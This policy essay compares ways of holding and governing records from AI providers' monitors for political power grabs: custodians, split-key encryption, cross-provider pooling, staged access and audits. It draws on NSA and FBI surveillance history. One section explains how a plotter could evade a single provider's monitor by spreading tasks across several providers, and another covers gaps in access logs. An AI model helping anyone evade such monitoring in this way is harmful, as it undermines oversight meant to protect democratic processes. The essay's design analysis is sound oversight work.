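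Both groups worried more about the future. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board pointed out that a government could loosen the rules after collecting the records. Clarke and colleagues warned that senior officials might one day decide that the database was "there for the plucking".

### Why Congress left the records with the phone companies

The two groups agreed that the NSA should stop holding the records but disagreed about who should hold them. Clarke and colleagues recommended the phone companies or a private third party, with searches only under a court order. The NSA's director told them the agency had also considered leaving the records in private hands. Clarke and colleagues suggested that Congress could authorise a private organisation to collect all the records in one place if searching several companies' databases proved too slow. They would also accept Congress requiring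 companies to keep the records for up to two years.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board opposed both the retention requirement and the third party. It thought the third party would raise hard questions about liability, oversight, security and expanding use of the records. It preferred to let investigators ask for particular records that the companies already kept. Two of its five members dissented from its recommendation to end the programme.

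Obama also had doubts about a third party holding the records. In January 2014, he said it would be carrying out what was essentially a government function, with more expense and possibly less accountability. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. A month later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection and left the records with the companies, without requiring extra storage or creating a new custodian. The NSA could still obtain records up to two steps from a suspicious number if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved.

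The new system still gave the government a large number of call records. In 2017, the NSA received more than 534 million, including duplicates, from orders for only 40 targets. In 2018, it deleted everything it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some records that it had no right to see. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and its legal authority expired in March 2020. A second review by the oversight board put the cost at $100 million and found that the programme had given the FBI new information only twice, which led to one investigation.

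Changing the custodian took a huge database away from the government but didn't stop it from obtaining hundreds of millions of records. The limit of two steps from a suspect was too loose, and it mattered as much as who held the data.

The companies didn't keep the records safe either. In April 2024, thieves took the call and text records of nearly all AT&T wireless customers from a cloud platform (Morris, 2024). The theft affected about 110 million people, and only a username and password protected the database (Krebs on Security, 2024). The stolen records dated from May to October 2022, plus one day in January 2023, according to AT&T's regulatory filing (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2024). Most were therefore at least 18 months old, and deleting them earlier would have greatly reduced the loss.

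### How AI conversations differ from call records

The AT&T thieves did not get the content of any calls or texts, but a thief who broke into an AI provider's store could read the coalition's legal strategy. Abdalla describes how AI agents connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may also see private messages, screenshots and login credentials. If the provider kept records of those sessions, the thief could use the stolen credentials to break into other systems.

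Phone companies also need call records for billing, so Congress could leave those records where they were. But a political monitor's scores and links would be new records, even if they stayed with the provider.

The searches would be different too. The NSA was supposed to begin with a suspect's number, but a monitor for fragmented power grabs has no suspect to begin with. It has to compare everyone's conversations, so it can't operate under a rule that requires suspicion first. A call record also shows that two phones were in contact, whereas a conversation with an AI system usually involves only one person, so the monitor has to infer who is working with whom and may get it wrong.

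These differences make a store of AI users' conversations more dangerous than the NSA's phone database, whoever holds it. Monitoring the conversations might be more useful than the NSA's programme, because text reveals more about a plan than the length of a call does. But intelligence officials supported the phone programme for years before outsiders with access to the files found how little it had achieved. Whoever holds the AI records should therefore have to show results early.

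### Comparing the five custodians

| Custodian | State compulsion | Self-interested use | Theft | Capture by plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Medium. The government needs a legal demand, which the company can contest | High. The company has critics, rivals and laws it wants to change | Medium. A break-in exposes one company's users | High if the plotters run the company |
| A government agency | High. The records are already inside the state | High. Officials could look up their opponents | High. One store holds everyone's records and attracts foreign spies | High. The president may appoint its head |
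| An independent body | Medium. Courts can still order it to disclose records | Lower. It sells nothing, but may exaggerate threats to protect its budget | High. It also has a single store | Medium to high, depending on who can appoint, fund and dismiss its leaders |
| Several bodies that must act together | Low if no government can coerce enough of them | Low. Misuse requires several of them to collude | Low for encrypted files. No protection while the monitor is reading them | Low if rival groups choose the members |
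| The user | Medium. Police can seize one person's device, but not everyone's at once | Low. The provider has nothing to search | Low. Most thefts expose one person | Complete. Plotters hold the evidence against themselves |

A government agency is the worst choice to hold citizens' records, because the aide's side may already control it. It isn't especially secure either. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

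A government can disable even an independent body by leaving its seats empty or firing its members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. More recently, President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and James (2026) argued in November, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, that the courts should defend the board's independence.

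The Supreme Court has since made such independence harder to guarantee. On 29 June 2026, it overturned a 90-year-old decision that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired without cause, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies* (Viviani, 2026) reports an exception for the Federal Reserve. Congress could argue that a custodian of political records deserves the same exception, but a designer shouldn't count on getting one.

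A private non-profit would avoid that problem, but it could still be subpoenaed. Courts might also treat it as part of the government, as a federal appeals court did in 2016 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that by law receives providers' reports of child abuse material.

Leaving the records with users protects the coalition best, but it makes the monitor almost useless because the aide could delete them. A provider could instead put the monitor on the user's device, as Apple planned to do in 2021 to find child abuse images. Security researchers objected that governments could make Apple search for other things, and the company dropped the plan the following year. The device also couldn't link one user to another without sending data out. User-held records do help in one case, when the provider has deleted a conversation but kept its score. The lawyer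 could then produce her own copy to prove she was preparing to oppose a delay.

### Splitting the key

With *split custody*, the provider encrypts the records and divides the key among several holders, so that a set number of them must agree before anyone can read the files. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. For a key that any three of five holders can restore, a computer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms a curve:

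f(x) = key + *a*x + *b*x²

Each holder receives one point on the curve, for x = 1 to 5. Three points are enough to determine the curve, and the key is its value at x = 0. Two points fit a curve for every possible key, so two holders working together learn nothing. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

Suppose a government could coerce each of the five holders with probability 20 per cent, independently of the others.

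- Exactly three give in: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- Exactly four give in: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- All five give in: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%
- Three or more give in: about 5.8%

Splitting the key therefore cuts the risk from 20 per cent to about 5.8 per cent. But if one government can coerce all five holders together, the risk returns to 20 per cent.

Holders should be spread across countries so that no government can coerce enough of them to open the files. Putting two of the five in different countries abroad doesn't lower the risk if one government can still coerce the other three together. The risk stays at 20 per cent, because three shares are enough. If that government can coerce only two together and the other three are each in a separate country, the risk falls to about 10.4 per cent, assuming that all the coerced shares end up in the same hands.

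In 1993, the US government proposed an encryption chip for phones, called Clipper, that broke this rule. Each chip's key would have been split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and part of the Treasury so that neither could listen in alone, but both belonged to the executive branch. The organisation that coordinates internet addresses has a better arrangement for the backup of one of its most important keys. Seven people from different countries hold shares that protect the backup, and five of them are needed to restore it.

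A 20 per cent chance of each holder giving in may also be too low for a crisis. If a president who had lost an election began arresting holders, and each had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, at least three of the five would give in 68 per cent of the time. Once each holder is more likely than not to give in, a three-of-five split is worse than a single holder.

Even honest holders may fail to answer a justified request in time. They may be travelling or waiting for legal advice, or they may refuse. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to do so. The table compares that risk with the risk of coercion, again assuming that the holders act independently.

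| Holders who must agree | Coercion opens the records | A justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring everyone to agree is clearly a mistake if investigators have a deadline, but even experts have required it. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel the result of its leadership election because the system needed all three trustees' shares of the key and one trustee had lost theirs. The association then lowered the requirement to two shares.

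A bigger limitation of split custody is that the monitor can't compare encrypted conversations, and getting three holders' consent for every comparison would take too long. The provider could instead run the monitor inside protected hardware and require the holders' consent only when a person wants to read something. The next section covers how these approvals should work. Even then, splitting the key would protect existing records much better than future ones, because the provider receives every conversation before encrypting it and a government could order it to start keeping an extra copy.

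### Pooling records across providers

The aide could also defeat the monitor by using several providers. If the monitor flags anyone who carries out three of the six listed tasks, the aide could give two tasks to each of three providers. No provider would flag the aide, but a monitor with access to all three companies' records would.

Dividing the tasks evenly takes some care. If the aide chose a provider at random for each task, only 90 of the 3⁶ = 729 possible distributions would give each provider exactly two of the six tasks. In the other 88 per cent of cases, at least one provider would see three or more. Pooling therefore helps mainly against plotters who deliberately divide their work, or groups whose members happen to prefer different systems.

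A pool would also be a larger target. If three providers each had 10 million accounts and a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break-in, thieves would steal the records of 600,000 accounts a year on average. A pool with the same chance of a break-in would have the same average loss, but a single break-in would expose all 30 million accounts, and thieves would get what each person had told all three companies in one file. A pool could afford better security but would also attract more capable thieves. A hostile government would also need to pressure only one custodian instead of three.

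Providers could get some of the benefit without combining their records. *Private set intersection* is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Each provider could mark accounts that looked slightly suspicious and compare only those. If 10 million people used both services and each company wrongly marked 1 per cent of them at random, about 1,000 innocent people would appear on both lists. The real overlap would be larger, because both monitors would mark the same election lawyers for the same reasons. The comparison might also miss an aide who used a different email address and payment card for each service.

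Companies already share information about misuse in several ways, most of them narrower than a political pool.

- The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Members use it to find copies on their own services. The database identifies files, not users, but outsiders still complain that they can't check what is in it.
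- Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share signals such as usernames and email addresses from accounts that broke rules against child abuse. Each company then investigates its own users.
- Transactie Monitoring Nederland came closest to a true pool. Five Dutch banks set it up in 2020 to analyse their business customers' payments together, in search of money laundering that no single bank could see. The banks began winding it down after the European Union passed stricter rules on such sharing in 2024.

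The first two work because a file or an account usually breaks a rule by itself, so the company that finds it can warn the others. When a power grab is split across companies, none of them sees a violation like that to report. Sharing a user's name anyway would mean telling competitors that the person's politics looked suspicious. If a monitor makes as many mistakes as the earlier examples suggest, providers should not pool political records, even though some careful plotters will escape.

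### Data trusts

Some proposals would put data in a *data trust*, where independent trustees control it for the benefit of the people it describes or for some agreed purpose. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts to the British government in 2017 as a way for organisations to share data for AI. In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed a stronger version, in which people would pool their legal rights over their data and trustees would owe them a duty of undivided loyalty.

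That duty would protect the coalition, because the trustees would have to contest a demand that the provider might prefer to obey. But the trustees would owe it to the aide too. A trustee who owed complete loyalty to every user could hardly help catch one of them, so the trust's founding terms would have to say when the public interest came first. Somebody would then have to define a power grab, which is the same problem the monitor raises.

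It also matters who sets up the trust. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an "Urban Data Trust" for data that it and others would collect in a new district of Toronto. Critics objected that a company with a stake in the data was designing its own overseer. The company replaced the trust with other proposals and abandoned the project in 2020. An AI provider that set up a trust for its own monitoring records would face the same objection.

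### Matching the custodian to the records

The best custodian for citizens' records differs from the best one for officials' records. The provider should normally hold the records of ordinary accounts, since it already has the conversations and any transfer creates another copy. It should delete them quickly. If it keeps any longer for political monitoring, it should encrypt them and split the key among holders in several countries. Groups that don't share the provider's interests should choose those holders.

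Officials' records need a different arrangement. A government won't send classified logs abroad, and a provider that needs government contracts may not want to hold evidence against a president. Forethought suggests that any government-run AI project have a governing board with members from several interested groups. A similar mix of groups could hold the key to government logs. The agency would store the encrypted files, and the five shares of the key could go to the agency, a court, the public auditor and the leaders of the two largest parties in the legislature.

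A president who controlled the agency and one party would have two shares and need a third to read the files. But investigating that president would require all three other holders to agree. With a third share, the president could open the files at any time and prevent anyone else from doing so. The agency could also stop logging, so each holder should receive a daily count of new entries. If the count dropped suddenly, the holders could act on that warning without opening the files.

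## Setting who may look, and who checks them

The people who can open the records need rules about when to do so. A provider could divide access into five stages, so that nobody learns a user's name until someone outside the monitoring team agrees that the evidence justifies it.

### Five stages from alert to action

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | What the provider logs | How it could go wrong |
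|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic alert | Software, at a threshold that outsiders have approved | Related requests from one account or group | The reason for the alert, with a random code in place of each account | The coalition triggers the same alert as the aide |
| 2. Review under pseudonyms | Two trained reviewers, working separately | The requests behind the alert, with names removed | Everything each reviewer opens, and a written reason for the decision | A reviewer recognises the coalition from a district or a date, or takes the aide's requests for routine work |
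| 3. Outside approval | Someone the provider can't dismiss | The reviewers' written case, and a reply from a lawyer who argues for the unnamed user | The decision and the reasons, including refusals | The approver trusts the reviewers too much, or takes so long that the aide has already acted |
| 4. Identification | A separate team that holds the list matching codes to accounts | The approval, and only for the accounts it covers | Who saw each name, and when | Someone leaks the coalition's names |
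| 5. Action | A senior safety manager, with outside approval for anything beyond refusing a request | The case so far, and what the name adds, such as the user's job | The action, its result and any appeal | The coalition loses its accounts days before a legal deadline, or the provider reports an aide who was only doing an assigned job |

OpenAI's published process for handling violent threats doesn't include outside approval.

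In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 90 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Suppose the reviewers clear 95 per cent of the innocent accounts, the outside approver clears 90 per cent of the remaining innocent ones, and each wrongly clears 10 per cent of the guilty accounts they receive.

- After the alert: 90 guilty, 10,000 innocent
- After the review: 81 guilty, 500 innocent
- After outside approval: 73 guilty, 50 innocent

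With the outside approver, the provider would identify 123 accounts, 59 per cent of them belonging to guilty users. Without the approver, it would identify 581, most of them belonging to innocent users.

These rates are probably too optimistic, because they depend on the approver catching mistakes the reviewers missed. If everyone reads the same written case, they may all mistake the coalition's recount plan for a plot. A lawyer arguing for the user could point out that any recount team needs a list of election officials.

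Pseudonyms also hide useful evidence from reviewers. The aide's job is some of the best evidence against the aide, but reviewers learn it only after the aide is identified. The team that holds the list could answer a narrow question before then, such as whether an account belongs to a government office. Reviewers should have no web access and no way to look up other accounts, so that it is harder for them to work out who the coalition's members are.

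### What the provider could do next

The possible actions differ mainly in how much harm they would do to an innocent user, and how easily the provider could undo it.

- Asking the user for an explanation does the least damage. But the aide could lie and would learn about the investigation, while an honest answer from the coalition might reveal its legal strategy.
- Refusing help with particular requests is easy to reverse, and nobody else needs to know. The aide could go to another provider, though, and the coalition might lose days it can't spare.
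- Closing the account could cut the coalition off from months of work. It may not stop a determined user either, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account showed.
- Telling an oversight body makes sense for an official's workplace account, and a government contract could authorise it in advance. For ordinary accounts, the Stored Communications Act limits what a US provider may volunteer.
- Telling the police is the hardest action to undo, and in the example the police may answer to the president. A provider should reserve it for imminent violence, under the rule it applies to everyone else.

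If there is no time for outside approval, the provider could act first and have the approver review the case within a day or two.

### How the FBI searched a similar store

The best-documented test of access rules like these is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added the section in 2008 to let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the collection for an American's name or email address. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving much else.

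In May 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court unsealed an opinion showing that the FBI had improperly used the database 278,000 times, as McBrien reported in *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023). FBI staff had searched it for information about crime victims, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and people arrested at protests after police killed George Floyd.

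One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. According to the Cato Institute, Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. Someone using a political monitor could similarly cite one suspicious contact as a reason to search for every donor to the coalition.

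FBI officials said these violations came before reforms that began in summer 2021, according to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence* (2023). But Justice Department lawyers found several thousand more improper searches in 2022 and 2023. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) describes searches for a US senator, a state senator and a judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

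### Which controls worked

The table draws on *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

| Control | When it began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it | 2021 | Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the next. One large cyber investigation had inflated the earlier figure |
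| A lawyer approves bulk searches | 2021 for 100 or more searches at once, 2023 for all | Auditors found tens of thousands of improper bulk searches from 2019 to 2021, but only two that failed the legal test after September 2023 |
| Staff write down their reasons | 2019, from a menu. 2021, in their own words. 2023, before the search runs | The share of audited searches that failed the legal test fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year to April 2025 |
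| The deputy director approves searches for politicians, political groups and journalists | 2022 | Auditors found no sensitive search that failed the legal test in the year to April 2025, but nine lacked the required approval |
| Penalties increase with repeated negligence | 2023 | In more than 800 cases, the FBI found six employees negligent. None had a second finding |
| Justice Department lawyers audit every recorded search for an American | 2024 | Of about 9,089 searches, 127 broke the rules. Most of the 68 that failed the legal test involved typing errors or missing filters, but 18 lacked enough facts |

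In April 2024, Congress wrote many of these controls into law and required approval for every search for an American.

The evidence is strongest for changing the default and for requiring approval of bulk searches, because the mistakes these controls targeted became much rarer. Requiring written reasons probably helped too, but some staff had found ways to read results without giving one, so the FBI began requiring the reason before the search. One employee had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid giving a reason.

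The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the penalties probably helped, but it couldn't measure the effect of any single reform because so many were introduced within a few years. Staff talked about "FISA jail", and several officials worried that agents had stopped making searches they should make. Searches for Americans fell again, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. They then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

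A provider could copy the controls with the best record by excluding political flags from its ordinary safety searches and requiring outside approval for any search for a list of people.

### The searches nobody recorded

The FBI's figures omit an unknown number of searches. One of its tools listed people who had been in contact with a foreign target and let agents choose whose messages to read. The FBI didn't count this as a search, so its system didn't require a reason or approval and kept no record for auditors to check.

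Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024. The FBI switched it off in early 2025 and brought it back after changing the system to record its use. The lawyers thought most of the earlier searches would have passed the legal test, because each narrowed a search that an agent had already made, but they had no data to check this.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, acknowledges the gap but says the reforms have had "a dramatic effect". Both points seem right. The huge improper searches for protesters and donors appear to have stopped, but nobody knows whether an agent used the tool to look up a particular politician.

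The dispute continued in 2026, when the surveillance court ordered agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Trump administration planned to appeal.

A provider could create a similar gap by accident, for example if its engineers read the records through a debugging tool that bypasses the log. Auditors should therefore test whether the log captures every way of reading the records, as well as check its entries.

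### Logs and audits

A *tamper-evident log* makes it hard for anyone to change an entry secretly. For each new entry, the system computes a short code from the entry and the previous code:

code₅ = H(entry₅, code₄)

H is a function whose result changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. An engineer who deleted a record of someone opening the coalition's files would break the chain of codes from that point on. If the provider sent the latest code to several outside bodies every day, they could detect the deletion. But the chain protects only what the system records, so it wouldn't have exposed the FBI's unlogged searches.

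Auditors who check a random sample can easily miss rare abuses. If one search in 100 is improper, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 is improper, an auditor has to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Auditors should therefore check every identification of a political user. They could also plant invented cases in which a governing-party group and an opposition group make identical requests, to see whether reviewers treat the two alike.

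Auditors also need money and independence. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau eliminated the office's top post and moved to fold it into another division. The public may not see the results of audits. In October 2025, a Washington think tank sued for records of an FBI audit of the bureau's Section 702 compliance (Dreid, 2025, *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs*).

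### Notice, appeal and published counts

The 2024 law requires the FBI to tell members of Congress promptly if it searches for information about them, unless telling them would impede an investigation. The rule doesn't cover donors or protesters.

A provider could go further and give everyone it identifies notice within 90 days, unless the outside approver agrees to a delay. It should preserve the evidence first, because the aide might delete it. Notifying the roughly 9,500 innocent users whom reviewers cleared under pseudonyms would frighten many of them, so the provider could instead publish how many there were.

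An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and can restore an account within days. The user needs to know roughly what the provider suspected to be able to answer it. A successful appeal should also remove the flag and any links based on it, or the next reviewer might make the same mistake.

The published counts should include refusals and reversals. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, remembered declining several requests for sensitive searches, but the bureau kept no count of them. Without that count, outsiders can't tell a careful approver from one who agrees to everything. A count of flags by party would be useful too, but the provider would have to record each user's politics to produce it. Auditors could estimate any partisan bias from their planted cases instead.

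Employees may know about searches that don't appear in any log or count, and they shouldn't have to leak documents to expose them. A provider should let staff report misuse directly to the outside auditor, and its confidentiality agreements should say so. This protection is weakest when only a few people know about the misuse, because the provider can easily guess who reported it.

### Expiry unless renewed

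When a power must be renewed regularly, its critics get a regular chance to demand changes. Congress passed the 2024 reforms in a law that also renewed Section 702, but in 2026 it couldn't agree on another renewal. In April, it extended the law by 10 days and then by 45, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June.

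The surveillance continued because the court had already authorised it until March 2027, and existing authorisations survive the repeal. Two Senate committee chairs also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. EPIC blames the impasse on Republican leaders who refused to allow votes on reforms.

The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. This safeguard was due to end before the surveillance did, though the department could choose to continue the audits. If a political monitor has an expiry date, the provider should delete the records on that date and keep every safeguard in place until then.

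### When the government is the suspect

Justice Department lawyers audit the FBI, but both answer to the president. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that the audits depend on "self-policing" by the executive branch.

Rules about job titles don't guarantee independence either. Congress barred political appointees from approving sensitive FBI searches, but the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino was not a career FBI employee when he became deputy director in March 2025, but the bureau appointed him through its career process, so he could approve those searches. The designer of a monitoring system should ask who can appoint and dismiss the approver.

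Judges are usually more independent. In January 2025, a federal district court ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches of one defendant's communications violated the Fourth Amendment, according to the ACLU (2026). An appeals court heard the case in April 2026. Just Security argues that requiring a warrant would also relieve agents' fear of punishment, because a weak application would simply be denied.

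But judges depend on what investigators tell them. The Justice Department's watchdog found errors in all 29 FBI wiretap applications it sampled, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). Investigators may also ignore a requirement to get a judge's approval. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches for evidence of a crime. By September 2021 it had never requested one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations.

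Requiring approval from both rival parties would make it harder for either to use the monitor against the other, but it could also cause deadlock. The president's party could protect the aide, and the opposition could protect the coalition. The US Federal Election Commission has this problem. No more than three of its six members may belong to the same party, and it needs four votes to open an investigation, so a party-line split blocks the case.

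That deadlock is useful for citizens' accounts, because the provider shouldn't identify an ordinary user if the parties can't agree that the user is plotting. Officials' workplace logs need a different rule. Otherwise, the president's party could block every investigation of the president. Under the split key described earlier, the opposition's leader, a court and the public auditor could open those logs without the agency or the governing party. The court should release only the entries that bear on the suspected power grab, so the opposition can't search the rest for embarrassing material.

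Any panel also needs a deadline. Some sensitive FBI requests waited weeks or months for approval, which would be too slow during a disputed election. The provider could preserve the evidence while the panel decides, and leave the user unnamed if the panel misses the deadline.

### What providers promise now

Most published promises concern government demands. The table compares OpenAI's with the requests EFF has made of AI companies.

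| What EFF wants | What OpenAI promises | What a political monitor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A warrant before the company hands over conversations | A warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies | The same protection for flags, scores and links |
| A commitment to fight bulk demands in court | Requests must clearly identify the accounts, but OpenAI doesn't commit to going to court | A refusal to search by political label |
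| Notice before disclosure | Notice, with exceptions for legal bans and emergencies | Notice when the provider's own staff identify someone |
| Regular counts, including bulk demands | Half-yearly counts by type of request | Counts of political flags, refusals and mistakes |

EFF thinks Anthropic could state its warrant requirement more precisely. Preservation requests are another weakness. On request, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days and then for another 90, and says only that it "may" tell the user. A government could therefore have the coalition's conversations preserved for about six months without the coalition knowing.

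Christakis argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that company policies and laws aren't enough and that the technology itself should also limit access. This fits the FBI's experience, where changing the default in its search software did more than years of guidance. Abdalla, writing for the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and civil society organisations, accepts that searching for a user by their prompt helped solve a serious crime, but warns that such searches could be misused without safeguards. She adds that privacy technology protects users only as well as companies implement it.

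### A checklist for judging a proposal

Anyone assessing a plan for political monitoring can ask its proposers these questions. A vague answer to any of them is a good reason to send the plan back.

1. Which power grabs would it catch that single-session checks and ordinary investigations would miss?
2. How many innocent accounts would it flag for each guilty one, and who outside the provider has tested this?
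3. Does it cover government customers and the provider's own executives?
4. Do ordinary safety searches exclude the political records by default?
5. Who must approve a search for a whole group, such as a campaign's donors?
6. Do staff have to write a reason before they see anything?
7. Who approves identifying a user, and who can dismiss that person?
8. Does the log cover every way of reading the records, including engineers' tools?
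9. Which actions can the provider take without outside approval?
10. When does an identified user find out, and how quickly can someone independent correct a mistake?
11. Will the provider publish refusals and reversals as well as flags?
12. If the president or the provider's chief executive were the suspect, who could still investigate?
13. When does the monitoring expire, and will the provider delete the records that day?
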